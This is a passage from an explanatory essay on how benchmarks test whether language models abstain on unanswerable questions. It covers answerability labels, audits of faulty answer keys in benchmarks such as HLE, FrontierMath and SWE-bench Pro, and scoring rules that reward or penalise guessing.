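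Moving a question to another image can leave it answerable by chance. "What colour is the car?" still has an answer if the new photograph contains a car. Asking about an object that is missing from the list of objects labelled in the image can also produce an answerable question, because an annotator may have left out a cup in the background that a model can see. A person who looks at the image and question together can catch both errors, but making the questions automatically then saves much less work.

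### False premises from real users

Questions with false premises are easy to invent, but they can be unlike the mistakes people make. For example, few people would ask when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*. CREPE, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues (2023), instead uses questions people asked on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Annotators found false presuppositions in about a quarter of them, including 751 of the 3,004 test questions, according to Wagner. The other questions serve as controls.

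The dataset records each false presupposition and its correction, so an evaluator can check whether a reply corrects the right mistake. This check is useful because a system could flag every false presupposition by challenging every question.

The labels depend on what the annotators know. For example, the question "Why do we use only 10% of our brains?" has a false premise, but an annotator who shared the misconception would label the premise as true. People can also reasonably disagree about whether an oversimplified premise is false, and Wagner notes some ambiguity in CREPE's annotations. Questions from real users avoid artificial wording, but their labels are harder to check than those in SQuAD 2.0.

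### Invented entities

A designer can also invent a country, species or person and ask an ordinary factual question about it. Wagner did this with countries, using the same question templates for invented and well-known real ones. The "unanswerable" label is easy to check because a search can confirm that the country does not exist. However, the name must not come from fiction. Wakanda is not a real country, but it has a capital in the Marvel comics, and a user who asks for its capital might want that answer.

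A question about an invented entity can be answerable if the benchmark supplies enough information. ALCUNA, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, has questions about real and fictional species and supplies properties of related species. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable only when this information is insufficient, so a system that abstains whenever it sees an unfamiliar name will get some questions wrong.

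To avoid strange names, Wagner also used real but less prominent countries, such as the Comoros, in a separate test about capitals. Wagner labeled these countries unknown, guessing from their low prominence that small models were unlikely to answer reliably, and counted any answer as an error, even a correct one. But by the working definition, the question about the Comoros is answerable because the country has a capital, and a model that replies "Moroni" should get credit.

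### Answerable controls and matched pairs

A benchmark with only unanswerable questions would give a perfect score to a system that always abstains. Benchmarks also need answerable questions, called controls, to show whether a system abstains selectively. The best controls resemble the unanswerable questions in topic, length, vocabulary and difficulty, so that a system can't use any of these to tell the two apart.

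The strictest version uses matched pairs, each made of an answerable question and a copy with one change that makes it unanswerable, such as the pencil problem with and without the total. Because the topic and most of the words are the same, a difference in the system's replies is better evidence that it detected the missing information. The original question also tests whether the system can solve the problem at all. If the system abstains on both versions, the problem may be too hard for it.

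MM-UPD scores its pairs by dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which the system answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. The table compares dual accuracy with the average of the accuracies on solvable and unsolvable questions for three invented systems. Each system chooses the right option for 80% of the solvable questions it answers.

| System | Correct on solvable | Correct on unsolvable | Average | Dual accuracy |
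|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Abstains at random half the time | 40% | 50% | 45% | 20% |

Always abstaining has the highest average of these strategies, though it is useless. A system that always does the same thing has a dual accuracy of zero. The random system has a dual accuracy of 20% because its successes on the two versions are independent (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

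If a is the accuracy on solvable questions and b is the accuracy on unsolvable ones, dual accuracy d must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ d ≤ min(a, b).

A system with 70% accuracy on each version could therefore have a dual accuracy anywhere from 40% to 70%. Near 40%, its errors on the two versions mostly fall in different pairs, for example because it abstains on both versions of one problem and answers both versions of another. At 70%, it gets both versions right in 70% of the pairs and both wrong in the rest. All these systems have the same separate accuracies, and therefore the same harmonic mean, which Hasanov and colleagues use as a summary for UNK-VQA, another visual benchmark.

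Even in paired questions, the edit that makes one version unanswerable can leave a clue. If a designer always replaces a number with "some", a system can learn to abstain on that word. Adding vague words to the answerable versions too, where they don't affect the answer, would make this clue less useful. The pencil problem already has "some pencils" in its answerable version.

### Testing for surface cues

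Designers can test whether the wording of questions contains clues to their answerability by training a simple classifier on the question text alone. If the classifier can predict which questions are unanswerable without understanding them, a more sophisticated system might be using the same clues. Wagner ran this test on SelfAware and CREPE with a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, learns a weight for each word, and combines the weights of the words in a question into a score.

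Wagner measured how well the scores separate the two classes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows the share of unanswerable questions that a detector catches against the share of answerable questions that it wrongly flags, as its threshold varies. The area has a simpler interpretation as a probability. Let s_U be the score of a randomly chosen unanswerable question and s_A the score of a randomly chosen answerable one, where a higher score means that the question is more likely to be unanswerable. Then

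AUROC = P(s_U > s_A) + ½ P(s_U = s_A).

For example, suppose three unanswerable questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The unanswerable question has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold or on how many questions are in each class.

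The bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware and 0.59 on CREPE. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects, so their vocabulary differs. In CREPE, both types of question come from the same forum and from consecutive periods. A high score on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise unanswerable questions in general. Detectors that read a model's internal state also did much worse on CREPE than on SelfAware in Wagner's tests.

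Some of the clues in SelfAware may be legitimate. A question about what is "best" is often unanswerable because it gives no standard, so the word is part of the reason to abstain. The classifier can't distinguish such clues from accidental differences between the sources of the questions. Pairs such as "Which is the best river?" and "Which is the longest river?" would still differ by one word, but a system would need to understand that word to see why only the second question has a definite answer.

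The bag-of-words classifier's score of 0.59 doesn't show that CREPE is almost free of clues, because a classifier that also considered word order, or had more training examples, might do better without checking any premises. Wagner calls the result a surface bound, but it shows only what this classifier could find.

Matched templates can have a different weakness. Wagner's questions about real and invented countries differ only in the country's name, but an unfamiliar name is a strong clue. The ordinary answer confidence of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner attributes this to lower confidence on names that the model recognises as fictional. A model could do well on this test and still accept a false premise about a familiar country.

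### Does the same problem affect UA-Bench?

UA-Bench, Ren and colleagues' test of whether models can identify why they should abstain, also takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different datasets:

| Part of UA-Bench | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | GAIA and MuSiQue, which need several facts or a web search | SelfAware |
| Reasoning | OlympiadBench, at the level of international competitions | GSM8K and MATH problems with missing premises |

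The answerable and unanswerable questions are easy to tell apart. For example, one answerable question asks which phrase someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008, while an unanswerable one asks what people born deaf hear when they think. In the reasoning part, a problem's difficulty often indicates its label, because the olympiad problems are all answerable and many of the unanswerable ones are school arithmetic. Ren and colleagues report no test for surface cues, so the size of their effect is unknown. Wagner's figure of 0.87 does not apply here, because it comes from comparing SelfAware's unanswerable questions with SelfAware's own answerable ones.

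A system that could only recognise where each question came from could get an attribution score of 100% on UA-Bench with an answer accuracy of zero. It would reply "Data Uncertain" to every unanswerable question and "Model Uncertain" to every answerable one. This would work because the attribution score covers only the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones that the system fails to answer correctly.

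The objection is less serious for Ren and colleagues' comparison of 18 existing models. Their prompt explains the categories but gives no examples from the datasets, so the models could not directly learn which source goes with which label. They could still treat a difficult style as a sign that a problem is answerable.

It matters more for Ren and colleagues' training method, which rewards models for replying "Model Uncertain" to very difficult problems and "Data Uncertain" to problems with missing information. On the reasoning part of UA-Bench, training raised Qwen3-4B's model-uncertainty score from 23.3% to 53.5%, while its data-uncertainty score hardly changed, from 68.6% to 68.5%. The model may have become better at recognising its limits, or it may have learned to associate difficult problems with "Model Uncertain", which UA-Bench never treats as the wrong kind of uncertainty for an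 olympiad problem.

Adding the original GSM8K and MATH problems as controls would help separate these explanations, but those problems would be too easy to cause much model uncertainty in many models. Deleting necessary conditions from some of the olympiad problems would be a better control. Both classes would then contain problems of similar difficulty and style, and a model would have to detect the missing condition to choose the right label.

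## Where the assumption of a knowable answer fails

Some benchmarks deliberately include unanswerable questions, but theories of language model errors often leave them out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Their explanation includes a simplified model, Arbitrary Facts, of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

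For each prompt c, the Arbitrary Facts model has a set R_c of possible answers, and exactly one of them, a_c, is chosen at random to be correct. The training text gives a_c with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise. The valid responses are a_c and "I don't know", and every other member of R_c is an error. A birthday has 365 possible dates, so 364 are errors.

Kalai and colleagues used this model to prove a lower bound on errors after the first stage of training. Ignoring some correction terms, a calibrated language model's error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

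The probability α_c can be zero, meaning the training text never gives the answer, but a_c still exists. The Arbitrary Facts model therefore covers a birthday that nobody wrote down, but not the birthday of a person who never lived. For a prompt about an invented person's birthday, all 365 dates would be errors and "I don't know" would be the only valid response. Error-free training text would contain no date for that person, so these prompts never count as facts that appear once. The bound gives no figure for how often a model would invent dates for them.

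The more general theorem in the same paper allows any division of responses into valid ones and errors, so it could include such prompts. But in their analysis of right-or-wrong grading, Kalai and colleagues again assume that a right answer exists, with at least one response earning a point and abstentions earning none. This makes abstaining strictly worse than guessing. If no response could earn a point, the two would score the same. The researchers also acknowledge that their definition of an error does not fit ambiguous questions, such as one about phones from a user who means landlines.

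Ignoring unanswerable questions can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests a system on answerable questions only, and it accepts 100 of them and gets 10 wrong. Its selective risk is 10%. Real users also ask questions that have no answer, and the system accepts 20 of those. All 20 replies are errors, so the system makes 30 errors in 120 accepted questions, a selective risk of 25%. If r is the error rate on accepted answerable questions and u is the share of accepted questions that are unanswerable, then

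selective risk = u + (1 − u) · r.

Here u is one sixth, so even a system that made no mistakes on answerable questions would have a selective risk of 16.7%. To keep selective risk below 12%, this system could accept at most two of the 20 unanswerable questions. A guaranteed error rate like Geifman and El-Yaniv's would not protect the developer, because it holds only for inputs like those in the labelled sample.

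### Auditing the answer key

Ordinary benchmarks also assume that every question has a knowable answer. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and its answer key marks one option per question as correct. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a manual check of 5,700 of the questions and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU contains errors. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty. The re-annotated set, MMLU-Redux, distinguishes questions with a wrong key from questions with no correct option or more than one.

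Audits of harder benchmarks have found higher error rates, although auditors define errors differently. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions at the limits of expert knowledge. In *Humanity's Last Exam results*, Scale AI's research director described the test as requiring "unambiguous answers". FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to review 321 chemistry and biology questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). About half of the official answers had support in the literature, about 30% contradicted it, and about 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI later found an error rate of 18% in its own check, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

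HLE's selection method helps explain these errors. Its makers wanted questions that leading models failed, and a model fails almost every question that has a wrong answer key. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models fail 98% of these but only 20% of the sound ones. From every 100 submissions, the filter keeps 4.9 faulty questions and 19 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about a fifth. If better models failed only 10% of the sound questions, it would rise to about a third. Human reviewers can catch some of the faulty questions afterwards, but their job gets harder as models improve and this share grows.

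*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all of HLE. Outside experts judged each question and answer, models attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the decision using both kinds of evidence. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The share of questions already fit for use was higher than the 27% approved unchanged, because some corrections affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring.

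GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team changed, and from 33% to 43% on all text-only questions. Some of this gain may come from the audit method. Reviewers looked for questions on which models disagreed with the answer key, so they were more likely to find errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them. The team also works for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

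FrontierMath, a collection of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

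Programming benchmarks use hidden tests instead of written answers. In SWE-bench Pro, a model has to change a program so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates the share at about 30%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

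The best models had already passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some tests check so little that incomplete work can pass. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering what the original programmers did. Broken tasks therefore don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

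### Wrong keys and faulty questions

A question with a wrong key is still answerable. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The chance of accepting a word is

min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two probabilities are those that the models give to the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The ratio is then 1, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1", because computer chips can calculate the two probabilities slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to 1, on the grounds that the question was about the algorithm and not the hardware.

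A chemistry question in HLE described a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules but gave masses that could not add up, so the correct reply was that its figures were inconsistent. After correction, the equation is 3 × protein + 3 × lipid = 101,553 daltons, and the lipid's mass is 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin.

A model that replies correctly to either kind of faulty item loses the point, but the repairs differ:

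| Item | Correct reply | Mark under the original key | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question, right key | The answer in the key | Right | None |
| Sound question, wrong key | The true answer | Wrong | Change the key and re-grade the stored replies |
| Question with no single answer | An explanation of the fault | Wrong | Rewrite or remove the question, and run the models again if it stays |

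Epoch AI made two kinds of repair in January 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the models' earlier solutions. Another had a wording error, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%.

FrontierMath's instructions require a model to submit a short program that returns an answer of a stated type, often a whole number. A wrong answer or no answer gets 0 points. The model can explain in its reasoning that a problem is self-contradictory, but it cannot submit that as its answer.

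Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound questions, 10 with wrong answer keys and 10 that contradict themselves. A system gives the true answer to the first 90 and explains what is wrong with the other 10. It has made no mistakes, but its accuracy is 80%. If the evaluator counts the objections as abstentions, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 11%. Another system that answers the first 90 the same way, but correctly guesses the answer the author intended for five of the contradictory questions, would have an accuracy of 85%.

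Guessing what a question's author meant can still be reasonable. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* criticises one of FrontierMath's public example problems as nonsense, and its writer believed nobody had reported the fault before. The problem's author agreed that a formula in it was nonsense but thought the criticism of the whole problem was too strong, because models had reportedly found approaches that gave approximately correct answers. The most useful reply to such a problem would point out the error and answer the question the author evidently meant to ask.

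Models seem to detect faulty wording only to a limited extent. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording of faulty HLE questions, each model's average stated confidence rose by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

### Questions with several acceptable answers

Some questions have more than one good answer without containing a mistake. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release in Britain and the United States on 16 November, so either date could answer the question of when it came out. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found in *AmbigQA* that more than half of the questions they examined from *Natural Questions*, a collection of real Google queries, were ambiguous. Many had seemed clear until the annotators looked at the evidence.

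In AmbigQA, a system must find every plausible answer and rewrite the question for each one so that only that answer fits. Asked when a film came out, a system would give both the premiere date and the general release date, each with a question that specifies the event. This makes an ambiguous question answerable by changing what counts as an answer. Annotation also takes more work because someone has to find all the answers, and an evaluator may wrongly reject one that the annotators missed.

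Ambiguity also affects what a confidence score means. Suppose a model has learned both dates, but the question doesn't specify which one the user wants, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. It would abstain at a threshold of 0.75. If the grader accepts either date, the model is certain to be right and should answer. If the key contains only one of them, 0.5 is an accurate estimate of its chance of getting the point. The model cannot infer the grading rule from the question alone.

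Almost every programming task has several acceptable answers, because different programs can do the same job. The independent audit of SWE-bench Pro found tests that required particular class names, which are labels that programmers choose for parts of their code. OpenAI lists overly strict tests and underspecified prompts as separate faults, but both can involve a requirement that a competent programmer could not infer. A benchmark designer can relax the test or add the requirement to the prompt.

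### Disagreement between annotators

Benchmarks often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This works well if the disagreements come from careless mistakes. If each annotator independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 94% of the time.

A vote is less useful when informed people disagree about the answer. Suppose that 60% of qualified people would choose answer A and 40% would choose B. About 32% of five-person panels would have a majority for B, which would then become the answer key. A panel of a thousand would almost always choose A, but about 400 members would still disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found this kind of disagreement when they asked people how likely one sentence was to be true given another. It persisted when they collected more judgments and gave people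 more context.

An audit's results also depend on how many people must object before a question counts as faulty. In Scale AI's review of HLE, the disagreement rate on a health-focused subset rose from 18% to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough, according to *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. This could explain some of the gap between Scale AI's error rate and FutureHouse's.

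Disagreement and doubt vary by subject. Among the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues did not approve at first, they judged over 92% of the mathematics questions well posed but 37% of the answers wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they judged no more than 30% of the questions well posed and were uncertain about most of the others. In engineering and the humanities, this may be partly due to the review process, which attempted repairs only in five subjects where experts could check the results reliably.

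Removing disputed questions would make a benchmark's answer key more reliable, but the benchmark could no longer test whether a system recognises a dispute. Keeping them requires a different standard for a good answer, such as describing the main positions or estimating how experts would divide. Estimating how experts would divide requires many more annotators, since five people cannot distinguish a 60–40 split from an 80–20 split with much confidence.

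### Open problems that stop being open

The opposite error occurs when a benchmark labels a question as having no known answer and someone later finds one. Mathematics has clear examples because published proofs are dated and computers can sometimes check them. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a catalogue of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty. All 68 were open in August 2026.

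A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the official run, five models each had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, proving one and disproving the other. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra and larger budgets, and across all its attempts the model solved five of the problems at least once. It solved one of them, problem 548, in only one of three attempts, at a cost of $363. Finding all five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Whether a problem is labeled as beyond a model's abilities therefore depends on how much money and how many attempts the evaluator allows.

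By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI released over 700 proofs that month, which solved many of them at once. A "no known answer" label from August would have been wrong for a quarter of these problems by the end of October. The status of most open questions will not change this quickly, because AI companies had made a particular effort to solve Erdős problems.

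Suppose an abstention benchmark had labelled all 68 problems as unanswerable. A model that gave correct proofs for the 17 solved problems and abstained on the rest would score 75%, while one that always abstained would score 100%.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids this problem because it has no answer key. The grader accepts any valid proof or disproof, so Epoch AI does not need to know in advance which one exists. Some other tests ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, and no submission can succeed if no such object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the developers of one such test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable.

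This format requires questions with a yes-or-no answer. Three of the 68 conjectures come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that some of their conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no model could solve them.

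Open problems can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on a problem about the "density" of sets of numbers, where "density" had three possible meanings. The system disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, while the third case remained open, so no single label could describe all three.

### Dated labels and models that search

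A label of "no known answer" is more useful with a date. For a model that cannot search the web, evaluators can compare that date with the model's training cut-off. Epoch AI can remove any problem that someone solved before a model's cut-off and compare all models on the remaining problems. It had no need to do this by its October update, because the latest published cut-off among the models it had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared.

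Removing problems makes a benchmark smaller and probably harder. If a later model's training data covered all 17 solutions, 51 problems would remain. Each would be worth 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.5, so chance would affect the score more. People will probably solve the easier problems first, so a model of the same ability would tend to score lower on the rest.

A training cut-off does not stop a model with a search tool from finding a newly published proof. Epoch AI disconnects the models from the internet and gives them a fixed library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. This prevents them from looking up new solutions, but it also removes online search, which mathematicians would normally let them use.

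Another approach is to allow searching and recheck every label on the day of the test. Someone then has to repeat the literature search for each test, and scores from different months are harder to compare because some labels will have changed. If labels have no dates, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether a model that answers an "unknown" question has invented the answer or found a recent one. The problem also affects questions whose answers changed after training, which AbstentionBench labels unanswerable. A model that searches for the current answer and gives it would lose credit for failing to abstain.

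### The cost of audits and objections

Audits take a lot of expert time. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews before any further discussion of disagreements. AI agents can save some of this time, but models that share a misconception may all reject the same correct answer, which could lead a hurried reviewer to change it.

One audit may not be enough. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, partly to deal with impossible tasks in an earlier benchmark. It abandoned the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after the later audit. Each correction also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones unless someone reruns the earlier models.

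A benchmark could also let models contest a question by stating what is wrong with it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and an objection would be a fourth. UA-Bench's "Data Uncertain" output is similar, but the benchmark scores only the category, not whether the model identified the specific fault.

If every objection to a faulty question earned credit, models could gain by objecting indiscriminately. A system that contested every problem in the original FrontierMath could have scored up to 42% without identifying any errors. Graders would have to credit only objections that identify a real fault. They could check objections against a written record of known faults, like the corrections in CREPE, but an expert would have to judge any new ones. If ten models each contested 5% of a 2,500-question test, experts would have up to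 1,250 objections to read, or fewer if some models raised the same ones.

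## Scoring rules that make abstaining the best choice

Most well-known benchmarks do not reward abstention, but a benchmark can do so in two ways. It can give credit for abstaining on questions labelled unanswerable, as SQuAD 2.0 does. This rewards a model for recognising questions without an answer, but it requires reliable answerability labels. A benchmark can also deduct points for wrong answers to any question, so that a doubtful answer loses more on average than it gains. This method needs only an answer key, and it rewards a model for recognising when it is likely to be wrong.

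### Binary grading

Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point and every other reply earns 0, including "I don't know". A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is can expect 1/365 of a point from naming a random date, which is more than it would get for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule.

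Suppose a model's estimates leave it uncertain which of n possible replies would earn the point, but give a probability of 1 that at least one would. The replies' individual probabilities then add up to at least 1, so the most promising reply has a probability of at least 1/n. That reply can't be an abstention, because an abstention can't earn the point. The model's best guess is therefore worth at least 1/n of a point on average, while abstaining is worth nothing.

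Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine used binary grading, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The model is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" could still score lower than an invented answer.

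The survey is small and dates from mid-2025, and some less prominent tests do accept "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the same work, gives the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct option is that nobody can tell.

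### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · L.

This is above zero when p > L / (1 + L). To make t the threshold for answering, a designer can therefore set the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t).

This is Chow's rule again, with an abstention scoring 1 point less than a right answer and an error scoring 1 + L points less. The table shows the penalties for four thresholds and the expected scores of answers with a 60% and an 80% chance of being right.

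| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 lowers the threshold to two thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the instructions told it to abstain. The 2026 version corrects the error.

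The 2026 version also presents the rule differently. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. To convert such a score s into the penalty version, subtract t and divide by 1 − t:

s′ = (s − t) / (1 − t).

This turns 1 into 1, t into 0, and 0 into −t / (1 − t). Because the conversion stretches and shifts every score in the same way, it doesn't change the best strategy or the ranking of models. Suppose t = 0.75 and a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. It averages 0.75 in the reward version and 0 in the penalty version, the same as a model that always abstains. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because the incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

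A model earns this reward, t, for abstaining on any question, including one it could have answered, whereas SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining only if the question is unanswerable.

### Combining credit and penalties

Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and p the chance that the model's answer is right if the question is answerable. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question and nothing for any other reply. (This example leaves out the partial marks in SQuAD 2.0.) Answering then earns (1 − u) · p points on average, and abstaining earns u.

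If u = 0.3 and p = 0.5, answering earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and abstaining earns 0.30, so the model should answer even though it has a 65% chance of being wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, answering earns 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 while abstaining still earns 0.30, so the model should abstain. Any penalty above about 0.08 makes abstaining better here.

The next table compares this question with two others that have the same 35% chance of a right answer. In the first row, the question is certainly answerable, but the model's answer may be wrong. In the last row, the model would certainly answer correctly if the question had an answer, but it may not have one. The numbers in brackets are the expected scores for answering and abstaining.

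| u | p | Credit only | Penalty of 1 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | Answer (0.35, 0) | Abstain (−0.30, 0) | Abstain (−0.30, 0) |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Answer (0.35, 0.30) | Abstain (−0.30, 0) | Abstain (−0.30, 0.30) |
| 0.65 | 1 | Abstain (0.35, 0.65) | Abstain (−0.30, 0) | Abstain (−0.30, 0.65) |

The reason for a model's doubt decides the best choice with credit alone, but makes no difference with a penalty alone, where only the overall chance of a right answer matters. The first row also shows a gap in the SQuAD 2.0 method. A model that is sure a question is answerable should guess, however unlikely it is to be right, just as under binary grading.

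Credit for abstaining also makes the best strategy depend on the mix of questions. If half the questions are unanswerable and a model can't tell which, abstaining earns 0.5 on average. Answering can't beat that, because it earns 0.5 only if the model gets every answerable question right. If only 10% of the questions are unanswerable, the same model should answer whenever p is above about 0.11. With a penalty for wrong answers and no credit for abstaining, the threshold stays at t whatever the mix.

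When a benchmark uses both, the model should answer only if

(1 − u) · p > t + (1 − t) · u.

The credit therefore raises the threshold from t to t + (1 − t) · u. For u = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the new threshold is 0.65.

If a model correctly classifies a question as unanswerable, answering loses L points and abstaining loses none. The model should therefore abstain however small L is, and extra credit for abstaining only increases the advantage. If the question is answerable, the model should abstain only when the threshold t is above p, its probability of answering correctly. If p = 0.8, it should answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9.

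An evaluator could in principle use this difference to test whether a model treats a question as answerable, by asking it at several thresholds. A model that abstains at 0.9 but answers at 0.5 must be treating the question as answerable. But if a model abstains at all three thresholds, the question might just be too hard for it, since it should also abstain at all three on an answerable question with p = 0.01.

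### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) relies on penalties alone. The benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones, so each should have a single correct answer. The models have no search engine or other tools.

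A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. The average is multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. If every answer is either right or wrong, abstaining is the best choice when the chance of being right is below 0.5. Partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, score 0 like abstentions, so a model can sometimes avoid the penalty by being slightly vague.

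Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Selective risk is instead the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. The table shows both for four of the 36 models at launch. The last three columns, apart from the 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, are calculated from rounded figures, and the selective risk leaves out partly correct answers.

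| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models, but its answers were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. It abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer, but it also knew far fewer answers. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the selective risk, and the hallucination rate can be a misleading guide to it.

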